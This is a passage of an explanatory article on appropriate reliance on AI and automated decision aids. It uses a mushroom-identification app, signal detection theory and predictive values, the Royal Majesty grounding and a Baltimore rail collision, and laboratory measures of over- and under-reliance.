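# Appropriate reliance on AI decision aids in everyday safety choices

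## What appropriate reliance means and the concepts needed to judge it

Appropriate reliance means following a decision aid when doing so leads to a better decision, and not otherwise. A decision aid is a system that gives a verdict or recommendation while a person makes the final choice. Examples include cockpit warnings, radiology software and phone apps that identify mushrooms from photographs. Engineering psychologists, who research how people work with machines, have studied the subject for decades, mostly by observing trained operators such as pilots and process controllers. Lay users, who have no professional training in the judgement the aid supports, now also ask AI systems whether a rash needs a doctor or whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

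If an app identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible from a photo and a forager eats it, the error is over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the app identifies the mushroom as poisonous but a forager who has picked similar ones for years eats it anyway. Both errors put the forager in hospital. Under-reliance does less harm when the forager throws away a good mushroom that the app correctly identified as edible, and loses only part of a meal. Always believing the app and always ignoring it are therefore both bad rules.

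Older literature uses different words for these errors. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation misuse, and neglect or underuse of it disuse. Disuse tends to get less attention because it rarely appears in accident reports, but it can also waste useful automation. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Over-reliance is sometimes defined more broadly for chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts delegating a decision that one should not have delegated at all, whether or not the system's answer is right.

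### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

The paper-mill example comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the agent fails. Reliance is the act of letting the aid's output determine what the person does. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the person's intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a forager with no expert within reach may act on an app they only half believe.

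A survey in which users rate their trust in an app cannot show whether they rely on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and pointed out that people can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. They also found that researchers disagree about what "appropriate" requires. Some count following any correct advice as a success, while others want proof that the person can tell good advice from bad. A forager who already recognizes a chanterelle before the app correctly identifies it passes the looser test, although the app changed nothing. Experimenters' scores therefore depend on which definition they use.

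Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an aid and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust should also change with capability, not only match it on average. Lee and See say trust has low resolution when a person trusts an excellent app and a poor one almost equally. Trust should also depend on which part of the aid is being used and when. An app might be good at identifying large, distinctive species and bad at small brown ones, or good in daylight and bad at dusk, so a single overall level of trust will be wrong for at least some of those uses.

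Lee and See name three kinds of information that could give a lay user well-calibrated trust: performance (the aid's record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Operators who work with the same system every day learn its record from experience. Most foragers cannot, since they see few verdicts and seldom learn which were wrong, so their initial trust has to come from reputation, hearsay and experience with other apps. Information about process and purpose is easier to get. A forager who knows that the app works from a photograph alone can infer that smell plays no part in the verdict, and one who knows that the makers meant it for curious walkers has a reason not to rely on it when choosing what to eat.

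A trusting temperament is a poor predictor of over-reliance. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when the system's reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7%.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Calibration requires some idea of what "reliable" means, and for an aid that sorts cases into dangerous and safe, one number will not do. The standard tool is signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s and 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists then took over. A hazard classifier has two outputs, a warning ("dangerous") and an all-clear ("safe"), and the world has two states, so there are four possible outcomes:

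| | The aid gives a warning | The aid gives an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| The case is dangerous | Hit | Miss |
| The case is safe | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Errors happen because different conditions can produce the same evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 can come only from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 can come from either kind, and taking more care with that one measurement will not remove the doubt.

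An aid can therefore do well or badly in two separate respects, discrimination and the choice of threshold. Discrimination is how little the two ranges of evidence overlap, and it improves only with better evidence or better use of it. The threshold is the level of evidence at which the aid switches from "safe" to "dangerous". Anyone with access to the settings can move it in a moment, but every move reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography. If the radiologist acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5%, she might find 80% of cancers and give false alarms to 20% of healthy women. If she acts at 2%, she might find 95% of cancers but give false alarms to 50% of healthy women.

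Which threshold is best depends on how common the danger is and on what each error costs. If correct decisions count as zero, the rule that Swets and colleagues and others use comes down to this:

best threshold = (share of safe cases ÷ share of dangerous cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The result is the likelihood ratio above which the aid should warn, where the ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is to come from a dangerous case than from a safe one. Suppose one mushroom in ten is poisonous and a poisoning is a thousand times as bad as a wasted mushroom. The threshold is then 9 × 1/1,000, or 0.009, so the aid should warn even when the evidence is a hundred times likelier to come from an edible species.

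### A thousand mushrooms

At a given threshold, a classifier's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe cases it clears. Suppose an app scores 90% on both, and foragers use it to photograph 1,000 finds, of which 100 are poisonous. The base rate, which is the share of dangerous cases among those the aid assesses, is 10%.

| | Flagged as dangerous | Cleared as safe | Total |
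|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Edible | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The app is right 900 times in 1,000, so its maker can truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. But a forager needs to know how likely the verdict on a single mushroom is to be right. Of the 180 flagged mushrooms, 90 are poisonous, so a warning is right half the time. Of the 820 cleared ones, 10 are poisonous, or 1.2%. The forager can't work out either percentage from "90% accurate" alone. An app that cleared every mushroom without analysing the photograph would also be 90% accurate here, but it would miss all 100 poisonous ones.

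How often the app's warnings and all-clears are correct also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of finds that are poisonous. If the same app is used in a wood where half the finds are poisonous, 90% of its warnings are correct and 10% of its all-clears are dangerous. Where only 10 finds in 1,000 are poisonous, it flags 108 mushrooms, of which only 9 are poisonous. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that even a sensitive car alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are rare. Parasuraman and Riley thought that operators often stop using an alarm because its designers neglected the base rate when setting the threshold.

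Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, a lower warning threshold would let this same app catch 99 of the 100 poisonous mushrooms instead of 90. It would also flag about 366 of the 900 edible ones, four times as many as before, so roughly one warning in five would be right.

The figures the forager needs are called positive predictive value, the probability that a case is dangerous given a warning, and negative predictive value, the probability that it is safe given an all-clear. In the first wood they are 50% and 98.8%. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested whether people do better with these values than with sensitivity and specificity. Seventy-two engineering students set the threshold of a simulated fault detector, knowing how common faults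 were and the penalty for each kind of error. One group also saw the predictive values for each setting they considered, another saw figures equivalent to sensitivity and specificity, and a third saw neither. When the fault rate changed, students with predictive values adjusted the threshold by nearly the right amount, while the other groups adjusted it far too little. In overall score, however, only the difference between the predictive-value group and the group with no extra figures was statistically reliable.

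No group responded properly to the seriousness of errors. When misses became more serious, the students moved the threshold in the right direction, but by less than a third of the distance they should have. That is the more worrying result for safety choices, where the harm from a miss should matter most. A maker can measure sensitivity and specificity once, because they hold wherever the same kinds of mushroom grow and people take the same kinds of photograph. But predictive values depend on the mushrooms a particular user checks, and the maker may not know what those are.

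### Following a warning and trusting an all-clear

An app's warnings and all-clears are worth different amounts, so how far to rely on each is a separate question. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, drew the distinction that most later work uses. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is taking no precautions because the system has given no warning. "Reliance" ordinarily covers both responses, so the phrases "following a warning" and "trusting an all-clear" are clearer.

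Meyer's argument, which Botzer and colleagues set out in full, compares what a person can expect from each action once the verdict is in. Count only the costs of errors, and the rule is to treat a mushroom as poisonous when

(probability it is poisonous × cost of eating a poisonous one) > (probability it is edible × cost of wasting an edible one)

The positive predictive value gives the probabilities after a warning, and the negative predictive value gives them after an all-clear. Of the flagged mushrooms, 90 are poisonous and 90 are edible, so the warning is wrong half the time. Following it still makes sense as long as a poisoning is worse than a wasted mushroom, which it always is. Among the cleared mushrooms there are 81 edible ones for each poisonous one, so eating on the basis of the app alone makes sense only if a poisoning is less than 81 times as bad as a wasted mushroom. Hardly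 anyone would accept that for a species that can destroy the liver, so the all-clear should not be trusted on its own, even though it is right 98.8% of the time.

This also shows a problem with defining over-reliance case by case, as following advice that is wrong. Of the 820 people who eat mushrooms the app clears, the 810 whose mushrooms are safe rely appropriately by that definition and the other ten over-rely, although all 820 saw the same word on the screen and had the same grounds for believing it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* instead treats reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and compares the person's results with the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. By that standard, eating whatever the app clears is an equally good or bad policy for all 820, and the 810 who come to no harm are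 only luckier than the other ten.

In theory the two responses should be independent, because how often all-clears are wrong has no bearing on whether to heed a warning, and vice versa. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*. Sixty students searched degraded images for the digit 3, a stand-in for luggage screening. In some blocks of trials, a red (warning) or green (all-clear) cue appeared before each image, and the researchers measured how far it shifted the students' own decision threshold. Making green cues less dependable (right 75% of the time instead of 95%) did not detectably change the response to red cues, but less dependable red cues did change the response to green ones. When a quarter of the red cues were false alarms, students stopped using the green cues altogether, even though 90%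 of those were correct.

Each condition had about fifteen students, so finding no effect in one direction is weak evidence that none exists. Still, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning (2014)* reports the same asymmetry, and earlier experiments with different aids found it too. If it holds outside the laboratory, users of an app that warns too readily will lose confidence in its all-clears as well as its warnings. With mushrooms, doubting the all-clears might even do some good. But the students learned after every image whether they had been right. A forager who throws away a flagged mushroom never finds out that it was edible, so the kind of false alarms that eroded the students' confidence would mostly go unnoticed.

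### When the user knows something too

So far the forager has brought nothing to the decision but a phone. Most people bring some knowledge of their own, and the hope behind any decision aid is that person and machine together will beat either alone. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much better they can do. Their measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence from dangerous cases and from safe ones, in standard deviations. Zero is guessing, and the mushroom app above has a d′ of about 2.6. For a person and a two-verdict aid whose errors are unrelated, the best the pair can reach is approximately

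d′ of the pair = √(h² + a² − 0.3ha)

where h is the person's own d′ and a is the aid's. Two equal partners with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3. Pair the same person with an aid of 2, and the best possible result is 2.06, barely more than the aid manages unassisted. An aid of 0.5 lifts the person only to 1.08.

Those are upper limits, reached only if the person gives the aid exactly the weight it deserves. Meyer and Kuchar expressed trust as the amount by which a person's threshold shifts between a warning and an all-clear, divided by the amount by which it ought to shift. A value of 1 means that trust is calibrated. Above 1, the pair's performance moves towards that of the aid alone, and below 1 it moves towards that of the person alone. Someone who trusts a weak aid too much can therefore do worse than with no aid, and someone who second-guesses a strong aid can do worse than the aid alone.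 The second problem appeared in the luggage-style experiment. In the groups with the better cues, obeying the colour every time would have given a d′ of 3.03, but the students, who had both the cue and the image, reached 2.39 at best.

A lay forager is usually worse than the app at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but that alone doesn't justify trusting the app when it says a mushroom is edible. d′ measures how well someone tells the two kinds apart and doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. The formula also assumes that the person and the aid make errors independently. A forager and an app that both judge a mushroom by the colour and shape of its cap will tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, so an "edible" verdict that matches the forager's first impression is weaker confirmation than it feels.

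## The grounding of the Royal Majesty and the design principles for trained operators

The passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995, partly because an alarm on its bridge compared two position estimates that had the same error. Its officers held valid licences, the weather was clear, and all the equipment worked except one cable. None of the 1,509 people aboard were injured, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. Lee and See cite it at the start of their review as a case of people trusting automation when they should not have. The fullest account is the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

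### Seventeen miles off course

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June. Before departure the navigator tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. About half an hour out he compared the ship's two radio positioning systems, GPS, which uses satellites, and Loran-C, which used transmitters on land. They agreed to within about a mile. The autopilot steered along a programmed track using the GPS position, and a radar screen showed the ship's position on a map of that track.

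At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had come away from its connector. The signal returned briefly, then failed permanently at 13:11. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, and estimated each new position from the last one using the ship's compass heading and speed. These estimates did not account for sideways drift from wind and current. An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship slowly westwards, and by the following evening it was about 17 nautical miles from its track, while the screen showed it within 200 metres of it.

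The NTSB says that the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, about the length of the whole voyage. The times in its report give about 33 and a half hours, counted from the first loss of signal. Lee and See's figure of 24 hours is too low on either count.

The receiver gave a one-second chirp as a warning, then showed DR (dead reckoning) and SOL (no satellite solution) for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably could not hear it, and the letters were very small. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's coordinates off the same screen every hour to plot them on a paper chart, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The receiver also had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had left unconnected.

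The main console did not change, because the two manufacturers had made incompatible assumptions. Raytheon's receiver marked its dead-reckoned positions as invalid, and Raytheon expected any connected device to check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks or a frozen position, and did not program the autopilot to check for the mark.

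As a safeguard, the autopilot continuously calculated a dead-reckoned position and compared it with the GPS position, sounding a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical however far the ship drifted. The officers probably did not know this. On earlier voyages, interference with the satellite signal had usually set off the alarm and made the radar map jump about, so they had learned to recognise a GPS failure by those signs, neither of which appeared this time.

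Any independent check would have exposed the drift. When the master had the Loran-C checked after the grounding, it gave the right position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the drift, because the ship must already have been many miles off its track, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The officers also plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots could not reveal its error. Someone had left the depth alarm at the harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual three. At three metres, it would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding.

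At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare on the water hid it, so he did not confirm it by eye. The target was probably another buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes cannot normally see. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never found the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and at 22:25 the ship struck the shoal.

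The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several clear signs. The officers had reason to trust the GPS, which had served the ship well for about three years. But it had not failed in this way during that time, so they had no reason from its record to expect such a failure.

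### A muffled alarm on the railway

Parasuraman and Riley discuss a rail collision near Baltimore on 4 January 1987, in which an important alarm was useless for a different reason. Three coupled locomotives belonging to Conrail, a freight railway, ran past a stop signal into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at over 120 miles an hour. Sixteen people died. A whistle in the Conrail cab should have alerted the crew to restrictive signals, but someone had muffled it with duct tape. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) to Conrail reports that, after the accident, investigators found that the idling engine of a neighbouring locomotive was enough to drown out the whistle.

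The investigators never established who had applied the tape, or when. Parasuraman and Riley usually attribute disuse to false alarms, but nothing in the NTSB's letter suggests that this whistle sounded without cause. It had to be loud and shrill to carry over the engine, and the NTSB thought it could be irritating. A person may therefore disable an alarm that is always correct just because it is unpleasant to hear. The case is not a clear example of disuse, since the NTSB also raised the engineer's drug or alcohol dependency and his poor record, and a working whistle might not have saved the train.

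The remedies for the two accidents are in tension. After the Royal Majesty, the NTSB wanted alarms that continue until the user silences them. Such an alarm is harder to miss, but it also gives people a stronger reason to muffle it with tape. On the railway, the NTSB wanted to limit the crew's choices. It wanted Conrail to fit equipment that stops the train if the engineer does not acknowledge a restrictive signal, and to move the valves that disable safety systems out of the crew's reach during a journey.

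### Showing what the aid is doing

People are bad at watching a reliable machine while they have other work to do. In flight-simulator experiments that Parasuraman and Riley describe, people caught over 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves. They caught far fewer when an automated system did the monitoring and they had other tasks. When watching the automation was their only task, they caught nearly all the malfunctions. So they were able to see the failures, but their other tasks distracted them. This is why an aid should make its state visible and interrupt the user when that state changes, because a busy user will not go looking for the change.

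On the Royal Majesty, this would have meant showing the source of the position on the main console and announcing any change. The NTSB also wanted future systems to compare independent receivers and alert the crew when their positions differed. A mushroom identification app would have a similar fault if it presented an answer from a blurred photograph in the same words and typeface as an answer from a sharp one, because the user could not tell that the evidence was weaker.

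Lee and See's three kinds of information about an aid would not all have helped the officers. Information about performance would have made matters worse, because the GPS had an excellent record. The officers needed information about process. An officer who knew that the position alarm compared two estimates from the same compass and speed log could have worked out that it would not sound if both were wrong. Information about purpose would also have helped. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the mid to late 1980s, when the satellite system was not yet fully operational and navigating by dead reckoning was common. A receiver that carried on without satellites was useful to a sailor who knew it was doing so, but it became dangerous when the cruise line connected it to an autopilot whose designers expected only satellite positions.

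### How much to automate, and at which stage

A designer must also decide how much of the job to give the machine. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the job into four stages and proposed choosing a level of automation separately for each. The table applies their stages to the ship and to a mushroom app.

| Stage | On the Royal Majesty | With a mushroom app |
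|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The receiver obtains a position | The phone takes a photograph |
| Analysing it | The screen places the ship on a map of its track | The app picks out features and lists lookalikes |
| Choosing an action | The autopilot works out a course correction | The app gives a verdict, "edible" |
| Carrying it out | The autopilot turns the rudder | The forager eats the mushroom |

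A common reference for levels of automation is the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale, reproduced in *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts while ignoring the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. A bare verdict of "edible" is at about level 4. The Council found no general answer to which level is right. It remarked that most people would let a washing machine run itself but would give a babysitting robot little or no freedom.

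The argument for limiting automation at the later stages is that people are more likely to catch the aid's mistakes when they make the decision themselves. Someone who receives only information has to keep thinking about the situation and may notice something that doesn't fit, while someone who receives a decision can skip that work. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) summarises the usual finding that, with more advanced automation, operators trust the aid too much and then lack the time and information to recover from its mistakes.

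*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the system worked, and tended to reduce workload. But it also left people with less understanding of what was going on, and worsened performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. An app crosses that boundary when it goes from listing lookalikes to labelling a specimen "edible".

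Other researchers dispute how general the trade-off is. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find it. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks carry over to experienced crews in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this research had not properly tested what happens when the automation fails. The dispute is unresolved. If expertise protects nuclear operators from the trade-off, that gives designers of consumer apps little reassurance, because foragers lack that expertise.

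### Graded warnings

When an aid gives only a warning or an all-clear, the user can't tell a case just over the threshold from one far beyond it, and has to treat them alike. Parasuraman and Riley suggested that users might trust alarms with several levels of likelihood more than yes/no alarms, because a false alarm damages trust less if it indicated only a possible hazard.

The evidence for graded alerts is weaker than the reasoning for them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had twelve student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft on course to pass too close. In one session the alert was either on or off, and in another it also had a middle level for borderline cases. The middle level brought no overall benefit. The pilots responded faster with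 it when the joystick task was easy, but slower when it was hard. Wickens and Colcombe describe an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues that found the opposite, with graded alerts helping on the alerted task when the other task was difficult.

One possible reason for the disappointing result is that moving doubtful cases to a middle level made the other levels little more dependable. With two levels, 36 of 46 warnings were correct, or 78%. With three, 30 of 37 top-level warnings were correct, or 81%, as were 10 of 21 middle-level ones. When no warning appeared, there was a real conflict 29% of the time with two levels and 28% with three. Twelve pilots are also too few to rule out a modest benefit. Grading should help more when the levels differ greatly in how often they are right, which a designer can check in the aid's test results before choosing the wording.

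In a further experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold so that the alert gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots followed warnings less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Frequent false alarms can therefore reduce compliance without worsening overall performance, at least when the user can check the traffic. Lay users often cannot check a warning, and the calls French poison centres received show what repeated false alarms can do outside the cockpit.

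### Explaining errors and practising for them

Users who see an aid make a mistake may stop trusting it altogether. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to use an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more.

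But the explanation also increased reliance when it was not warranted. It made the aid's errors seem understandable without making the students comparably better at predicting them. An explanation helps calibrate trust to the extent that it shows users when the aid is more likely to be wrong. For example, learning that the aid can mistake shadows for a person should lower users' trust in it on slides with shadows but not on other slides. The virtual mushroom hunt experiments test whether explanations help lay users reject bad advice about mushrooms.

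Training can do more than an explanation, because an instructor can make the aid fail in front of the trainee. The Royal Majesty's second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, during which he watched other officers and used the equipment under supervision. He took no exam and had no simulator training, although STN Atlas sold simulator courses. If a fault occurs once in three years at a random moment, an officer who trains aboard for three weeks has about a 2% chance of seeing it. In a simulator, an instructor can show the trainee this fault on the first day by disconnecting the antenna.

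It also matters which failures operators experience in training. The crew had previously seen GPS failures that set off an alarm, which taught them to wait for one. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the NTSB asked the cruise line to provide formal training at the start and at intervals afterwards, and to make sure that officers checked their position against landmarks, depth soundings and more than one instrument. Officers who routinely make these checks do not need to foresee how the GPS will fail.

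### Dermatologists who did not follow the aid

The ship's officers relied too much on a system that had worked well on board for about three years. In a 2025 experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues, reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists relied too little on an AI aid that was new to them. The 223 participants had 15.5 years of experience on average. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the aid's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the aid was 80% accurate and had set it to give wrong ratings on five of the 24 images.

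When dermatologists were wrong at first and the aid was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the aid was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their final accuracy was 65%, about one percentage point better than without the aid. Copying the aid every time would have been 79% accurate.

Participants who trusted the aid more followed it more often when it was right, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers when it was wrong. More experienced dermatologists relied on it slightly less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A design that simply raises or lowers trust would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

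Some features of the experiment probably exaggerated the reluctance. Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved most of the way towards good advice could still be counted as having rejected it. They also chose the aid's errors at random, regardless of difficulty. A real aid is more likely to fail on hard images, which would give an expert some clue about when to doubt it. Participants did not learn which answers were correct until the end, so they had no chance to adjust. The experiment does show that a stated accuracy figure has little effect on its own, even among dermatologists.

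### What the principles take for granted

All of these principles come from workplaces and depend on things a workplace can supply, starting with training. It makes sense to give a ship's officer information and leave him the decision because he knows what a depth sounding implies. An app that pointed out a mushroom's gills and listed its lookalikes, but gave no verdict, would leave the decision to someone who may not know which features matter. The pooled experiments suggest that a verdict does more harm when it is wrong, but they do not show that a novice would do better without one.

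Operators also get many trials with feedback. Every voyage of the Royal Majesty ended in a port, which showed whether the navigation had been right. Foragers get little feedback, and it can mislead them. With the app in the earlier example, one in 82 of the mushrooms it clears is poisonous. A forager who eats 50 of them has a better than even chance of eating no poisonous ones, and the app's record will then look excellent.

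Clear evidence about a device's reliability does not change everyone's trust in it. Pak and colleagues asked 146 people to read short stories about consumer devices, including a blood glucose meter and a blind-spot alert, and to rate on a seven-point scale whether the character should trust the device. Students gave reliable devices 5.6 and unreliable ones 3.5, but the ratings from military cadets and adults of around 70 did not differ significantly by reliability. Older adults' ratings depended much more on the kind of product, with 6.3 for transport and 3.8 for health. Participants had nothing at stake, and a single device represented each combination of product type, reliability and stage of automation, so the particular devices may explain some of the differences. Still, a designer cannot assume that a display of reliability that works for students will work for older adults, or that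 trust in a car's warnings predicts trust in a health app.

Lay users also usually lack known base rates. An engineer can use a plant's maintenance records to see how often a pump fails and set the alarm threshold accordingly, but a forager has no such records for the wood they are walking in.

An employer can also test a tool before staff depend on it. Testing each part separately is not enough, as the Royal Majesty's receiver and autopilot showed. The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects, would probably have revealed the flaw in the combination. The maker of a mushroom app can test its software but does not control the phone's camera, the light in the wood or the user's choice of what to photograph, which also affect the result.

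The last assumption is that someone is responsible for how people use the aid. A cruise line can order its officers to compare two sources of position and can check whether they do. A railway can fit a device that stops the train. A forager can adopt a similar rule and eat only what an expert has also identified, but no employer will notice if they break it.

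## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance in the laboratory

To find out whether an aid changed someone's decision, an experimenter has to know what the person would have decided without it. A forager who throws away a mushroom after an app calls it poisonous may have followed the app, or might have thrown it away anyway. Experimenters usually solve this by having the participant decide alone, see the aid's advice, and decide again. Psychologists developed this procedure to study how people take advice from other people, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it with AI.

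### Real and fake hotel reviews

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 200 people recruited online. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. Online workers had written the fakes for earlier research, so the experimenters knew the right answers. After each judgement, the participant saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. Each correct answer earned 12 cents. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews but not on the 16 that counted, and they were not told how accurate the AI was.

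Half the participants saw only the verdict. The others also saw an explanation, in which the software highlighted the words that influenced the verdict and showed the direction and strength of each word's influence.

The AI was right about 86% of reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that it was right about exactly eight. They needed enough wrong advice to see how people responded to it. The AI's lower accuracy on these reviews matters later.

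### Two scores

When the first decision and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid, so Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out. They give one score for the cases where only the aid was right and another for the cases where only the person was right:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the aid was right

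relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the aid was wrong

Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each sort 100 mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an app. The app classifies 75 correctly, and so does each forager at first. On 60 mushrooms, the forager's first answer matches the app's (55 are correct and five are wrong), and the forager keeps it. On the other 40, the forager's first answer differs from the app's.

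| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forager wrong, app right (20 cases) | Switches in 16 | Switches in 4 |
| Forager right, app wrong (20 cases) | Keeps answer in 16 | Keeps answer in 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Final answers that match the app's | 80 | 80 |
| Final answers that are right | 87 | 63 |

Anna and Ben agree with the app equally often, and each switches to the app's answer in 20 of the 40 disagreements. But Anna has been helped by the app because she mostly switches when it is right, while Ben has been harmed because he mostly switches when it is wrong.

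The two scores are most useful together. A forager who followed the app in every disagreement would score 100% and 0%, one who never followed it would score 0% and 100%, and one who tossed a coin would score about 50% on each. In a task with two possible answers, the scores add up to 100% for anyone who accepts good and bad advice equally often. A higher total means the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

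### What the explanations changed

Without explanations, participants in the hotel experiment averaged 30% for relative AI reliance and 72% for relative self-reliance. This means they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer, and the similar rates suggest they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 72% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

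With explanations, relative AI reliance rose to 39%. Relative self-reliance was 69%, which was not a statistically significant change. Participants now accepted 39% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. The evidence is thin, since the rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

The effect on accuracy was small too. After seeing the advice, the group without explanations fell from 55.5% correct to 53.9%, and the group with explanations rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. The difference between those two changes was statistically reliable, but Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people with the AI did no better overall than people alone.

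Most people are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. This limits what the experiment can show about experts, but it makes the participants a fair stand-in for lay users. People who cannot judge a review have little basis for judging advice about it, just as a novice who cannot identify a brown mushroom has little basis for judging advice about the mushroom.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

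Many experimenters use simpler measures. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer. Each measure appears in eight of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, and the Berlin trial of a symptom checker and ChatGPT also reports how often users switched. These rates show how much influence an aid has, but they don't distinguish Anna from Ben, who both have an agreement rate of 80% and a switching rate of 50%.

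When the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial movement towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

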